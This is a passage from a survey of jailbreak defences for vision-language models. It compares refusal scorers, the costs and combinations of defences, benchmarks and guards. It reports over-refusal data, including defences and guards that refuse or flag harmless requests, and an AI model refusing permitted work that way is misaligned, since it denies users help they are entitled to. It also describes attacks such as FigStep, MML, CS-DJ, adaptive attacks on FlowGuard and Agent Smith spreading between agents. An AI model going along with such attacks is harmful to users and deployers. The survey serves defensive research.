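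The over-refusal audit used 28,000 answers to harmless tasks derived from MMBench, from eight models in seven configurations. The phrase list flagged 7,532 of them as refusals. A language model from Anthropic's Haiku family then judged nearly all the flagged answers and a tenth of the rest. From its labels, Nutfullin and colleagues estimate about 138 real refusals, or 0.52% of the usable answers, which means the phrase list's count was about 55 times too high.

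Most of the false flags came from the safety prompts. Of the 7,376 flagged responses that the Haiku model classified as real answers, 90% came from configurations with the reasoning prompt. That prompt tells the model being tested to consider whether a request is harmful, illegal or unethical, so the model would write that it was "not harmful, illegal, or unethical" and then answer the question. These answers were flagged because "harmful" and "unethical" are on the list of refusal phrases. Other flags came from ordinary uses of listed phrases, such as "I cannot determine" in an answer about an unclear picture.

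The estimated refusal rate of 0.52% is rough. The Haiku model was given only the first 1,500 characters of each answer and not the question. It labelled 580 answers twice and was consistent 95.3% of the time. The two scorers in the blank-image study agreed equally often, but consistency means much less here because refusals were so rare. The reported rates imply that the model labelled three answers as refusals both times and 27 others inconsistently. The estimate for one configuration reached 3.2%, and some uncertainty intervals extended to 10.9%. The tasks were also ordinary questions, so these prompts could still cause many refusals of sensitive but harmless questions. However, a return to refusal rates of 97% or more is very unlikely.

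The list also made mistakes on attacks. Nutfullin and colleagues compared it with the Haiku model on 246 answers:

| | Haiku: harmful | Haiku: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase list: harmful | 30 | 42 |
| Phrase list: not harmful | 13 | 161 |

The Haiku model confirmed 30 of the 72 answers that the list labelled harmful, a precision of 41.7%. The list caught 30 of the 43 answers that the Haiku model labelled harmful, a recall of 69.8%. The two scorers agreed on 77.6% of the answers, but chance would give 63.5%, so kappa is only about 0.39. The team did not choose these answers at random, so the figures show that the list flags harmless answers and misses harmful ones, but not how common these errors are in general.

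They now apply three tests before treating a result as evidence:

- The intended input must have reached the model, and the stated attack and defence must actually have run.
- The score must belong to the text that a user would have seen.
- The label must measure what it is supposed to measure, which requires checking it against a separate judgement of the answer's meaning.

Three of the seven benchmarks failed at the first step. The code for MM-SafetyBench printed the wrong piece of text in the images. JailBreakV's multimodal set had images for only 360 of its 2,000 entries, and the software could send the others as text without warning. The third benchmark's attack patches were supposed to be computed, but they were printed text and a random rectangle.

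The other four benchmarks passed the known input checks but failed the second test, because only their total scores were kept, so nobody can tell how many answers were empty. Three Qwen models had returned only empty answers to the harmless tasks when prompted in the format that the safety tests used. The scoring rule counted an empty answer as safe, so a model that returned only empty answers would have had a perfect safety score.

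Without answers to read, we can't tell from the scores on the remaining benchmarks which defence is safer. On FigStep, for example, the reasoning prompt raised InternVL3.5-8B's safety score from 88.2% to 100%. The model may have refused more often, or it may just have used more of the words on the list.

### Which defences the errors favour

The effect of a phrase list depends on the rule that uses it. VLGuard's rule counts an answer as harmful unless it contains a refusal phrase. The rule that Nutfullin and colleagues audited counts an answer as harmful only if it contains a phrase such as "follow these steps" and no refusal word.

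| Answer to a harmful request | VLGuard's rule | The audited rule | Actually harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | Safe | Safe | No |
| Harmful steps plus a listed refusal word | Safe | Safe | Yes |
| Refusal in unlisted words | Harmful | Safe | No |
| Irrelevant or empty answer | Harmful | Safe | No |
| Harmful steps with no listed phrase | Harmful | Safe | Yes |

Phrase lists count any answer that contains a listed phrase as a refusal, which can make a defence look safer than it is. Safety prompts benefit most, because they can put those phrases into the answer. AdaShield's prompt even specifies "I am sorry" as the reply. CoCA probably benefits too, since it amplifies a safety prompt's effect on each word the model generates. On harmless requests, the same error can make these defences look more obstructive than they are, because ordinary answers that contain the phrases are counted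 as refusals.

Training on written refusals gives a defence a fairer advantage. VLGuard trains the model to refuse in standard phrases, so checking responses against the list of refusal phrases correctly identifies its refusals, but may miss differently worded refusals from a model with a competing defence.

VLGuard's rule most penalises defences that make answers harmless without an explicit refusal. Examples are ECSO, whose last step asks for a harmless answer, and MLLM-Protector, which rewrites harmful answers. The unlearned RMU model gives mostly irrelevant answers, so it would appear almost undefended under this rule and almost perfectly defended under the audited one. Defences that correct hidden states can be scored as safer or less safe than they are, as the change of scorer in the audit by Yin, Bodin and colleagues showed. A detector that blocks a request outright avoids the problem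 because there is no answer to misjudge.

Phrase lists are still in use. *Compositional Unalignment*, from November 2026, measures over-refusal with VLGuard's list so that its results can be compared with earlier work. The list includes "self-care", "positivity" and "harm reduction", which often appear in helpful answers, so the paper treats its over-refusal rates as upper bounds.

Scoring by meaning has its own problems. Yu, Bae and Moon, in *Revisiting VLLM Safety Evaluation*, find that standard benchmarks often count a harmless answer as unsafe when the model responded only to an innocent part of a harmful input. For example, a model might describe the background of a picture and never mention the weapon in it. Their scoring method also checks whether the answer engages with the harmful part of the image. Without that check, the ASR would overstate how much harmful help the model gave.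 But such an answer is not evidence of safety either, because the model may have failed to notice the weapon.

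## What each kind of defence costs, and whether they work better together

The choice of defence depends partly on who applies it. A company that hosts an open model on its own machines has the same options as the model's developer, if it has the data and computing power, while a customer of a closed model has fewer options.

| | Changing the weights | Correcting hidden states or decoding | Checking the input or output |
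|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Host of an open model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer of a closed model | Only through a tuning service, if the vendor offers one | No | Yes |

Output checks need no training data and no changes to the model, which Chen, Li and colleagues count as an advantage. Some other inference-time defences do need data. AdaShield-A needs harmful queries to build its pool of prompts, and JRS-Rem needs 100 examples to find its direction.

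Some methods fall between the two kinds. In *SafetyReminder*, Tang, Xin and colleagues observe that jailbroken models tend to put warnings at the start or end of an answer and seldom in the middle. They train a soft prompt, a short run of adjustable vectors, to make the model notice harm partway through. Every few tokens, the system adds the soft prompt to the answer so far, and a classifier checks the resulting hidden state for signs of harm. If it finds none, the system removes the soft prompt. Over six tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average ASR fell from 76.1% to 5.0%. The model's weights stay frozen, but the method needs 512 examples to train the soft prompt, another 512 for the classifier, and full access to the model's internals.

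### Four defences on one model

The resources that defences need are hard to compare across papers because research teams use different models and hardware. *EVA*, from May 2026, measured four defences on InternVL3.5-8B with a single Nvidia A40 GPU.

| Defence | Preparation | Run time, relative to no defence | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | None | 8 times | 13.1% |
| AdaShield-A | 1.2 hours | 1.05 times | 3.0% |
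| VLGuard | 2.0 hours | 1 time | 1.8% |
| EVA | 0.8 hours | 1 time | 0.9% |

The ASR is an average over 18 attack settings, and the undefended model's average is 17.9%, based on the paper's figures. JailGuard has the longest run time but stops only about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. It takes eight times as long because the model answers eight altered copies of each input. A host can process the copies in parallel to keep the wait short but still needs enough computing power for all eight, and a customer of a closed model would pay for eight answers instead of one.

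AdaShield-A took longer to prepare than EVA, even though it is an inference-time defence. It adds 5% to run time, but its largest drawback here is a fall in the MM-Vet-v2 score from 69.1 to 46.2.

The gap between VLGuard and EVA is small, and nearly all of it comes from two benchmarks, MM-SafetyBench and MultiTrust. EVA may have had an advantage on MM-SafetyBench because it was prepared using generated scenes combined with printed words, the same format as that benchmark's hardest images. VLGuard is also one of the less compute-intensive ways to retrain a model, since it doesn't simulate attacks throughout training as SafeMLLM does.

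### How EVA edits the weights

EVA is a training-time defence, but it calculates the change in the weights directly instead of training the whole model on examples. It treats certain layers of the language model as a lookup table. A vector k, called a key, represents what the model is currently processing, and the layer turns it into a value v = Wk, where W is a matrix of weights. A jailbreak works, on this view, when the key for something harmful retrieves a value that leads to compliance. EVA replaces that value in four steps:

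1. GPT-4o picks out the word that carries the harm in a request, such as "hack". EVA places the word in several sentences and averages the keys it produces.
2. EVA finds the image token most strongly linked to that word by the model's attention weights, and averages its keys in the same way.
3. With the weights frozen, it searches for values that make the model reply "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." A penalty discourages changes to the answers to harmless queries.
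4. It then updates the weights so that the harmful keys lead to the new values:

new W = W + R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the harmful keys, and R is the difference between the new values and those W currently gives. C summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and reduces the change in directions that such text uses heavily.

Suppose there is one harmful key, k, with k·k = 9, and C has the same strength, 1, in every direction. The edit moves the output for k 9/(1 + 9), or 90%, of the way to the safe value. A key at right angles to k gets the same output as before. In practice, EVA spreads the change over several layers.

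This takes 200 examples, compared with 2,977 for VLGuard, and the developers suggest repeating it whenever someone discovers a new attack. It depends on editing the right image token. Editing a random one on Qwen2.5-VL-7B stopped the attacks but reduced the MM-Vet-v2 score from 56.9 to 10.4. Editing three tokens instead of one had a similar effect on InternVL3.5-8B.

EVA also refuses without explaining why. When its developers aimed for refusals that included an explanation, the ASR on MM-SafetyBench was 16.3%, compared with 4.0% for the single stock reply.

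The developers also recomputed attack images against the edited weights, which they could do reliably only on LLaVA-1.5-7B. There, 12.5% of the new images succeeded and none of the old ones did, compared with 63.5% without the defence. For InternVL3.5-8B, they reused images computed on LLaVA, so the low attack success rates for VLGuard and EVA on that model are weak evidence that either defence resists attackers who have the defended model's weights.

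### How much time a defence adds

Long and colleagues timed defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 50 harmful and 50 harmless queries. Their fine-tuned model was trained on 2,000 preferred answers from SPA-VL and 5,000 ordinary examples.

| Defence | Seconds per harmful query | Seconds per harmless query |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.51 | 3.56 |
| AdaShield's fixed safety prompt | 3.10 | 3.76 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.92 | 4.36 |
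| Fine-tuning and safety prompt | 1.89 | 4.34 |
| Caption added to every query | 3.73 | 4.88 |

Harmful queries often take less time with a defence because refusals are short. Most users send harmless queries, so the right-hand column matters more for a host's costs. The safety prompt added 6% there, close to the 5% that EVA's developers measured for AdaShield-A. Captioning added 37%, though ECSO itself would usually add less because it writes a caption only after flagging an answer as harmful.

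Fine-tuning added 22% to run time, more than the safety prompt did. A retrained model does the same amount of work per token, so it probably wrote longer answers. The usual claim that training-time defences add no run time is true per token but not always per query.

A detector can limit the extra work to suspicious inputs. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) test this against attacks that fill the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. A small classifier built on CLIP gives each input a score between 0 and 1. The system passes low-scoring inputs to the model unchanged and refuses high-scoring ones. For those in between, it adds five examples of safe behaviour before the user's question.

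The classifier added 9.4% to 17.6% to the response time of Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL models. The percentage was lower for larger Qwen3-VL models, probably because the classifier takes the same time whichever model it protects. Preparing it required 1,040 examples, half of them harmful requests written by GPT-5. On five open models, the defence lowered the attack success rate of image attacks from 51–68% to 24–34%. It did better than AdaShield and ECSO in the same tests, but a host would still get only partial protection in exchange for slower responses.

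### When retraining becomes cheaper

Retraining is a one-off cost, while a check costs something on every query. Let T be the GPU time for retraining, P the GPU time for preparing the check, t the time an undefended model takes to answer, and m the run time with the check relative to no defence. Retraining uses less GPU time overall after

N = (T − P) / (t(m − 1))

queries. The table below assumes that an answer takes 3.5 seconds, roughly what Long and colleagues measured on undefended LLaVA, and that the GPU handles one query at a time. It takes the other figures from the InternVL3.5-8B comparison. For the detector, it assumes the same percentages as on Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL and ignores preparation time.

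| Check | Extra time per query | VLGuard is cheaper after | EVA is cheaper after |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 24.5 s | 290 queries | 120 queries |
| AdaShield-A | 0.18 s | 16,500 queries | The first query |
| Detector with added examples | 0.33–0.62 s | 12,000–22,000 queries | 4,700–8,800 queries |

A service that answers 10,000 queries a day would reach all of these thresholds within three days. Servers usually process many queries at once, which lowers the GPU time per query. If that cut GPU time per query to a tenth, the thresholds would be ten times higher, and VLGuard would start to use less total GPU time than AdaShield-A after 165,000 queries, or just over two weeks at the same daily rate.

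However, computing power is probably the smaller part of the cost of retraining, because somebody also has to collect the examples, choose the training settings and test the new model. If this work costs as much as 100 extra GPU-hours, VLGuard becomes cheaper than JailGuard after about 15,000 queries, but cheaper than AdaShield-A only after 2.1 million, which would take the same service about seven months. A host that replaces its base model twice a year might never reach that point. The case for retraining is much stronger for a developer that releases open weights, because everyone who downloads the model benefits from the same training run.

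### Combining defences on LLaVA-1.5

A host can combine different kinds of defence. Long and colleagues tested 28 defences and combinations on the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and explained the results by two mechanisms. Safety shift raises refusals of all requests, while harmfulness discrimination widens the gap in refusals between harmful and harmless requests.

They told these apart by asking LLaVA-1.5-13B whether it would comply with or refuse each request and measuring the probability it gave to refusing. Safety prompts and fine-tuning mostly caused a safety shift. Rewriting the query, by adding a caption or a statement of what the user wants, mostly improved discrimination. Adding noise did little. The measure is only a rough guide to behaviour, because its ranking of the defences correlated at 0.59 with the ranking by actual refusals.

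The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first column uses harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench and ordinary harmless ones that the team added. MOSSBench's requests are harmless but look sensitive.

| Defence | Harmful refused, MM-SafetyBench | Harmless answered | Harmful refused, MOSSBench | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 98% | 14% | 97% |
| Safety prompt | 12% | 96% | 32% | 96% |
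| Fine-tuning | 20% | 95% | 50% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning and safety prompt | 56% | 93% | 61% | 72% |
| Fine-tuning and six worked examples | 60% | 90% | 65% | 77% |
| Caption and stated intention | 9% | 97% | 20% | 98% |
| Stated intention and safety prompt | 36% | 97% | 51% | 86% |
| Caption and safety prompt, image removed | 96% | 25% | 93% | 16% |

Combining two defences that both cause a safety shift raised refusals of harmful requests more than anything except removing the image, which made the model nearly useless. Combining two ways of rewriting the query kept the model helpful but barely made it safer. With a stated intention and a safety prompt, the model answered more harmless requests but refused fewer harmful ones than with fine-tuning and a safety prompt.

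The rows that combine fine-tuning with a prompt directly test adding an inference-time defence to a retrained VLM. With both fine-tuning and the safety prompt, the refusal rate for harmful requests on MM-SafetyBench was 56%, compared with about 25% expected if each defence had stopped the same share of attacks as it did alone. On a small version of JailBreakV-28K, the refusal rate was 71%, only slightly above the 66% expected on the same assumption.

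Part of the large gain may come from the scorer, which matches responses against a list of refusal phrases and so tends to give higher scores to safety prompts. Adding the prompt could have turned safe answers that the scorer did not detect into refusals that it did. Response time for harmful queries fell from 2.92 to 1.89 seconds, which is as consistent with this explanation as with a real increase in safety.

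The benefit of adding a safety prompt also depends on how strong the training is. A model fine-tuned on VLGuard and ordinary examples refused 97% of MM-SafetyBench's harmful requests without a prompt, so a prompt would have had little left to stop, but the model answered only 43% of the harmless ones. Adding a prompt is more promising for a lightly trained model, though the combination can still reduce how many harmless requests the model answers. LLaVA-1.5-13B with fine-tuning and the safety prompt answered only 62% of MOSSBench's harmless requests, down from 96% with no defence.

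### Testing combinations across stages

A dozen available defences can be combined in far too many ways to test them all. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, narrow down the combinations, starting with 19 attacks and 15 defences. They pick the most effective attacks from several families, discard the defences that most reduce the quality of ordinary answers, test the remaining defences at each stage, and combine the best across stages.

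Some of the models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, can take images, but all the attacks and test questions were text, so the results can't be treated as results for VLMs. The study also covers only input guards, prompt changes and output guards, not retraining. The method would carry over to VLMs, but it would need image attacks and guards that read images, and could treat retraining as another stage.

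Luo and Han give each family of attacks a fixed number of tries and count a harmful goal as reached if any try succeeds. Fixing the number of tries is worth copying, because comparisons of attacks or defences can otherwise be very misleading. Plain harmful requests to Vicuna, with no jailbreak, reached 58% of the goals within 5 tries and 98% within 80.

They recommend three combinations for different priorities. The fall in ASR is an average over five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

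| Priority | Combination | Fall in ASR | Change in answer quality | Size of the guards (parameters) | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two input guards, a safety prompt and three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 s |
| Answer quality | Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 s |
| Low memory | Two input guards | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | None |

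The largest combination needs guards with more than five times as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter Llama model used to measure the delay. Moving from the second combination to the first also adds 1.68 seconds per query but stops only a few more attacks.

Llama Guard 3 alone cut the ASR by 67.0% when checking outputs, and WildGuard, another guard model, cut it by 70.8%. Together they cut it by 83.7%, less than the 90% or so expected if their misses were unrelated. Guards that do the same job probably tend to miss the same attacks, so adding a second one lowers the ASR by less than you would expect from its performance alone.

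The recommended combinations also cut the ASR by 85% to 100% on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The two larger combinations blocked 7% to 8% of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, while the two input guards alone blocked 1.2%. Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on undefended models, so these figures don't cover attackers who design requests to get past a particular set of guards.

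## What the benchmarks and surveys leave unmeasured

A defence's published results apply to the attacks, base models and scorer that its developers chose. OmniSafeBench-MM, a benchmark released in December 2025, covers a wider range of all three. It includes 13 attacks, 15 defences and 18 models, and its harmful requests cover nine domains and 50 narrower categories. Each request is worded as a question, an order or a statement. But its defence results cover only a small part of this range.

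### A stricter definition of success

OmniSafeBench-MM scores each answer on three scales:

- Harm (H), from 1 to 10, is how serious the consequences would be if somebody acted on the answer.
- Alignment (A), from 1 to 5, is how fully the answer does what the request asked.
- Detail (D), from 1 to 5, is how explicit the answer is and how little outside knowledge a reader would need to act on it.

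An attack counts as successful only if H, A and D are all at least 3. An answer with H = 8, A = 4 and D = 2 is seriously harmful but vague, so the attack counts as a failure. An answer that scores 3 on every scale counts as a success and raises the ASR as much as a successful answer with H = 10.

Under this rule, five white-box attacks on MiniGPT-4-13B had success rates from 15.4% (ImgJP) to 62.9%. The developers think the rates are fairly low because the answers lacked detail, with average detail scores between 1.9 and 2.9. They say they can't tell whether the model withheld detail or couldn't write a better answer.

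The alignment score helps distinguish safety from weak vision. One of the attacks, MML, encodes the request before putting it in the image, so the model has to decode it. MML succeeded only 0.3% of the time on DeepSeek-VL2, where the average alignment score was 1.2. Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted most of the attacks, averaged between 2.0 and 2.5. If a typical refusal scores about 2, DeepSeek-VL2 probably failed to work out the request rather than refusing it.

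The average detail score includes failed attacks, so a high average does not by itself show that successful jailbreaks produce explicit, step-by-step answers, as the developers infer. GPT-5 averaged 3.7 for detail on FigStep, but only 4.2% of those attacks succeeded, so most of that detail must have been in safe answers.

### Thirteen defences on one model

The main comparison of defences tests four black-box attacks on GPT-4o: FigStep, MML, CS-DJ and HIMRD. CS-DJ scatters the request through a collage, and HIMRD divides it between the image and the text. The table gives the attack success rate with each defence in place.

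| Defence on GPT-4o | FigStep | CS-DJ | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 23.0% | 56.6% | 12.9% |
| QGuard | 2.6% | 18.7% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| MLLM-Protector | 4.6% | 14.9% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| AdaShield-S | 1.3% | 9.1% | 37.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.5% | 18.4% | 19.9% | 7.6% |
| ECSO | 8.3% | 13.2% | 27.5% | 5.7% |
| DPS | 3.1% | 10.5% | 42.1% | 5.0% |
| UniGuard | 6.3% | 3.5% | 49.5% | 3.9% |
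| CIDER | 9.2% | 3.2% | 55.5% | 10.1% |
| JailGuard | 9.1% | 3.1% | 56.1% | 10.1% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 8.5% | 19.1% | 55.6% | 3.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 9.4% | 21.6% | 55.7% | 1.3% |
| ShieldLM | 9.1% | 21.1% | 56.3% | 7.2% |
| LlavaGuard | 9.2% | 21.4% | 56.3% | 12.1% |

No defence was best against all four attacks. JailGuard and CIDER did best against CS-DJ but hardly affected MML. QGuard, which asks questions about the input, stopped nearly all MML attacks but few CS-DJ attacks.

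These results have no matching figures for over-refusal, utility or cost. An image full of encoded text looks unusual, so a guard could stop MML by flagging anything odd, including a harmless puzzle or a screenshot of code. QGuard's 0.1% might therefore come with many refusals of harmless requests, or with none.

The 13 defences in the table all work outside the model, so they could run on any of the 18 models. The only other model in the paper's defence tables is LLaVA-1.5, which the developers used to test VLGuard and CoCA against the same four attacks. An appendix chart covers three models but pools their results, so it can't show whether a defence that works on one model also works on another. MMJ-Bench tested fewer defences but covered 122 of its 192 combinations.

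The LLaVA-1.5 results are even less informative, because two of the attacks barely worked on the undefended model. CS-DJ never succeeded, and MML succeeded 0.7% of the time. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of jailbreaks on text-only models, measure a defence by the share of successful attacks it stops:

ν = (α − α_d) / α

where α is the attack success rate without the defence and α_d the rate with it. VLGuard lowered HIMRD's rate from 20.2% to 1.2%, so ν is 0.94. For CS-DJ the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which has no value. The test says nothing about whether VLGuard or CoCA would help a model that CS-DJ can jailbreak.

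VLGuard appears to have made LLaVA-1.5 slightly more vulnerable to MML. The rate of harmful answers rose from 0.67% to 1.13% according to the paper's table, but from 0.93% to 1.73% according to its text. The developers suggest that safety tuning can create rare new weaknesses. That is possible, but the rates are consistent with a test of 1,500 requests. If that was the test size, the table shows an increase from 10 harmful answers to 17, which could easily be chance.

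The paper has other inconsistencies. The text describes ShieldLM's rates as consistently low, at about 8% to 21%, but the table lists 56.3% for MML. The most successful style of request is orders according to the appendix, but questions according to the caption of the accompanying chart.

### Commercial models

OmniSafeBench-MM also tested commercial models without an added defence. The results describe models from 2024 and 2025, whose developers have since released newer ones.

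| Model | FigStep | CS-DJ | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.2% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.2% | 14.3% | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 9.7% | 23.0% | 56.6% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 13.9% | 23.4% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.8% | 32.0% | 50.7% | 30.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Flash | 24.3% | 47.5% | 28.3% | 33.1% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were much harder to attack than the others. MML was the most effective attack on four of the six models, and CS-DJ was the most effective on Claude and Doubao. A test that used only FigStep would have made GPT-4o look fairly safe.

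In MMJailBench, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 was the most resistant of their 16 models and the open model GLM-4.6V the least. GPT-5's ASR of 2.17% still amounts to about 354 harmful answers over 16,320 inputs. That rate is an average over fixed inputs, whereas a real attacker would concentrate on whatever had worked.

Results like these can't show whether training-time or inference-time defences work better. A commercial model's low attack success rate may come from trained refusals, from a filter around the model or from both, and someone who sees only the answers can't tell which. To compare the two kinds of defence, a developer would have to publish results for the same model with its filters on and off.

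### Attacks that don't need the image

Many VLM defences look for problems in the image, so they may miss a request disguised entirely in text. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B against nine attacks. Three used only text, three used only the image and three used both. The table shows each defence's average result within each group, for requests from MM-SafetyBench.

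| Defence | Text-only attacks | Image-only attacks | Combined attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 63.7% | 92.6% |
| CIDER | 49.0% | 13.2% | 23.0% |
| MirrorCheck | 48.8% | 14.6% | 24.7% |
| ECSO | 52.6% | 8.1% | 13.5% |
| UniGuard (prompt version) | 41.8% | 53.3% | 78.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 6.9% | 8.5% | 13.5% |
| FlowGuard | 11.7% | 6.6% | 8.7% |

ECSO stopped most of the image attacks but almost none of the text-only ones, which give it no image to replace. CIDER and MirrorCheck, which compare the image with a cleaned or reconstructed version, had the same weakness. Llama Guard 4 did best on the text-only attacks. In MMJailBench, over a third of the framed requests succeeded without an image, so the gap left by the three image-based defences is probably large in practice.

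FlowGuard is Yeon and colleagues' own method. It runs the model three times, with only the text, with the image and a neutral request, and with both together. Each run gives a probability for every possible first token of the answer, which makes three distributions: Pₜ, Pᵥ and Pₘ. FlowGuard then measures how far Pₘ is from each of the other two, how well Pₜ and Pᵥ agree, and whether combining the inputs makes the model more certain:

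synergy = ½ [entropy(Pₜ) + entropy(Pᵥ)] − entropy(Pₘ)

Entropy measures uncertainty. Suppose the model has only two possible first tokens. If the text alone and the image alone each leave the model split 50–50, both entropies are 1 bit. If the combined input moves the split to 90–10, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits and synergy is 0.53. If the separate inputs each give 90–10 and the combined input gives 50–50, synergy is −0.53, which suggests that the image and text conflict.

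An anomaly detector learns the typical values of these four measurements from 10,000 harmless questions about photographs and flags inputs that differ. It needs no examples of attacks. It wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless inputs. Yeon and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker on text-only attacks and suggest pairing it with a defence made for text.

The results for the other defences are hard to reconcile with those in OmniSafeBench-MM. Llama Guard 4 lowered FigStep's success rate from 84.0% to 4.1% on LLaVA-1.5 here, but only from 9.7% to 9.4% on GPT-4o. A guard that checks only the input should classify a request the same way whichever model receives it. Part of the difference may be that GPT-4o had already refused the plainly harmful requests, leaving only those that a guard also tends to miss. The two papers also used different requests and scorers. A developer choosing a guard could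 reach opposite conclusions from them.

### Attackers who know the defence

In their August 2026 survey, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues point out that researchers evaluate many defences without considering adaptive attackers. This is true of OmniSafeBench-MM's defence tables, which use only ready-made attacks, and of MMJ-Bench and the July 2026 audit of directions. Ready-made attacks give a lower bound on the risk, because an attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on them.

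Some developers have attacked their own defences. Yeon and colleagues tested their detector, FlowGuard, against an attacker with full access to the model who tried to get a harmful answer while keeping FlowGuard's measurements normal. No setting of the attack achieved both, but FlowGuard's AUROC fell from 0.942 on ordinary attacks to as low as 0.78 before the attack stopped working. In a second test, an attack that coordinated the image and the text succeeded 86.4% of the time without a defence and 11.2% of the time with FlowGuard.

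Attackers who knew how the defence worked also did better against EVA and against ECSO with a decoy image, but this knowledge hardly helped against JRS-Rem. A successful adaptive attack shows a real weakness in the defence, but a failed one could be due to either a strong defence or a poor search for attacks.

Developers have little reason to keep looking for successful attacks once their defence has survived the ones they tried. Independent teams with time to study each defence would give a better estimate of its robustness.

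### Video, audio and harm that is only implied

Attackers can also use audio and video against models that accept them. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guards detect harm in these inputs. It collected about 184,000 inputs from 37 datasets and tested eight dedicated guards and seven general models prompted to act as guards.

The guards detected harm about equally well in text, images and audio, but much less well in video. The last column of the table covers harmless videos paired with instructions worded like those in known jailbreaks.

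| Guard | Text caught | Image caught | Audio caught | Video caught | Harmless videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 89% | 96% | 89% | 65% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 95% | 93% | 31% | 59% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 86% | 93% | 95% | 26% | 8% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 87% | 97% | 99% | 8% | 29% |
| MultiGuard | 96% | 99% | 97% | 98% | 68% |
| Average of all guards tested | 86% | 89% | 90% | 42% | 39% |

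MultiGuard caught nearly all the harmful videos, but it also flagged 68% of the harmless ones and 55% of blank clips. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B had the same problem. Without these two, the average detection rate for video falls to 31%. When text and audio accompanied the video, the average across all guards rose to 93%, so the guards are probably weakest at detecting harm that only the video conveys.

Training on video safety data doesn't guarantee good results on new videos. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B, which was trained on such data, caught every harmful input in one video benchmark but only 8% of those in the table's set. It also flagged 47% of a set of ordinary questions about videos, so its perfect score may partly reflect a general tendency to flag inputs.

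The guards also struggled with images when the harm was only implied. In one dataset, the text and image are each harmless but unsafe together, and the guards caught 39% of these inputs on average. They caught 43% of MML's encoded requests. They also flagged 46% of harmless images that came with jailbreak-like wording, such as a request for the best way to do the activity shown. Many of the guards seem to react to the wording of known attacks rather than to the combined meaning of the image and text.

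Further training made two of the models more prone to false alarms. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni-30B as a guard on part of their own data, which raised its jailbreak detection score from 67.7 to 88.9 but lowered its score for avoiding false alarms from 88.6 to 76.2. MiniCPM-o-4.5 gained 47.5 points on detection and lost 30.7 on avoiding false alarms. VLGuard training had a similar effect on LLaVA-1.5's answers to text requests.

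Omni-UBench tests guards but doesn't test how the models they protect respond to inputs that get through. A harmful video that gets past a guard does damage only if the model understands the video and complies.

### Conversations and agents

The defence tests in OmniSafeBench-MM and MMJ-Bench use attacks that consist of a single request with one image. Attackers can also build up to a harmful request over several turns. Xu, Hu and colleagues list five such methods among 34 attacks on text-only models. A defence that checks each message separately could let them all through, since no single message has to look harmful.

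FlowGuard leaves multi-turn conversations and multiple images to future work. Its method compares text with a single image. A second image would add more ways for the inputs to interact, and a conversation would require tracking how the measurements change from turn to turn.

Agents are VLMs that take actions, such as opening web pages or sending messages. Li, Zhao and colleagues describe a 2023 attack in which altered images made agents leak users' conversations. Chen, Li and colleagues describe Agent Smith, in which an image that jailbreaks one agent spreads to almost all the others as they interact. Measuring only the success rate of single answers would miss most of this harm. A tester would have to check what the agent did in the first attack and how many agents were compromised in the second.

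Defences tested on written answers may do worse on agents. In the visual grounding study by Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B refused far fewer harmful requests when it had to mark a place in the image than when it had to write an answer.

### Small samples and repeated tries

An ASR of zero is less reassuring when it comes from a small test. If every one of n attacks fails, the true rate p could still be as high as

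p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

before the chance of seeing no successes drops below 5%. With 40 requests, the number used for one of the attacks on SafeMLLM, p is 7.2%. With 100 requests it is 3.0%, and with 1,500 it is 0.2%. The calculation assumes that the test requests are a random sample of what attackers would ask, which they seldom are.

Yeon and colleagues ran their tests five times with different random seeds and report that FlowGuard's rates varied by about half a percentage point. This range doesn't cover the uncertainty from the choice of requests. They also checked 100 automatic labels by hand and agreed with 96, which is good agreement, but errors in 4% of labels could considerably change a measured rate of only 6% to 14%.

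The average rate also hides how an attack's successes are distributed. Xu, Hu and colleagues propose a measure of stability, for which a tester repeats the attack several times on each request and calculates the success rate for each one:

β = standard deviation of (α₁, …, α_K)

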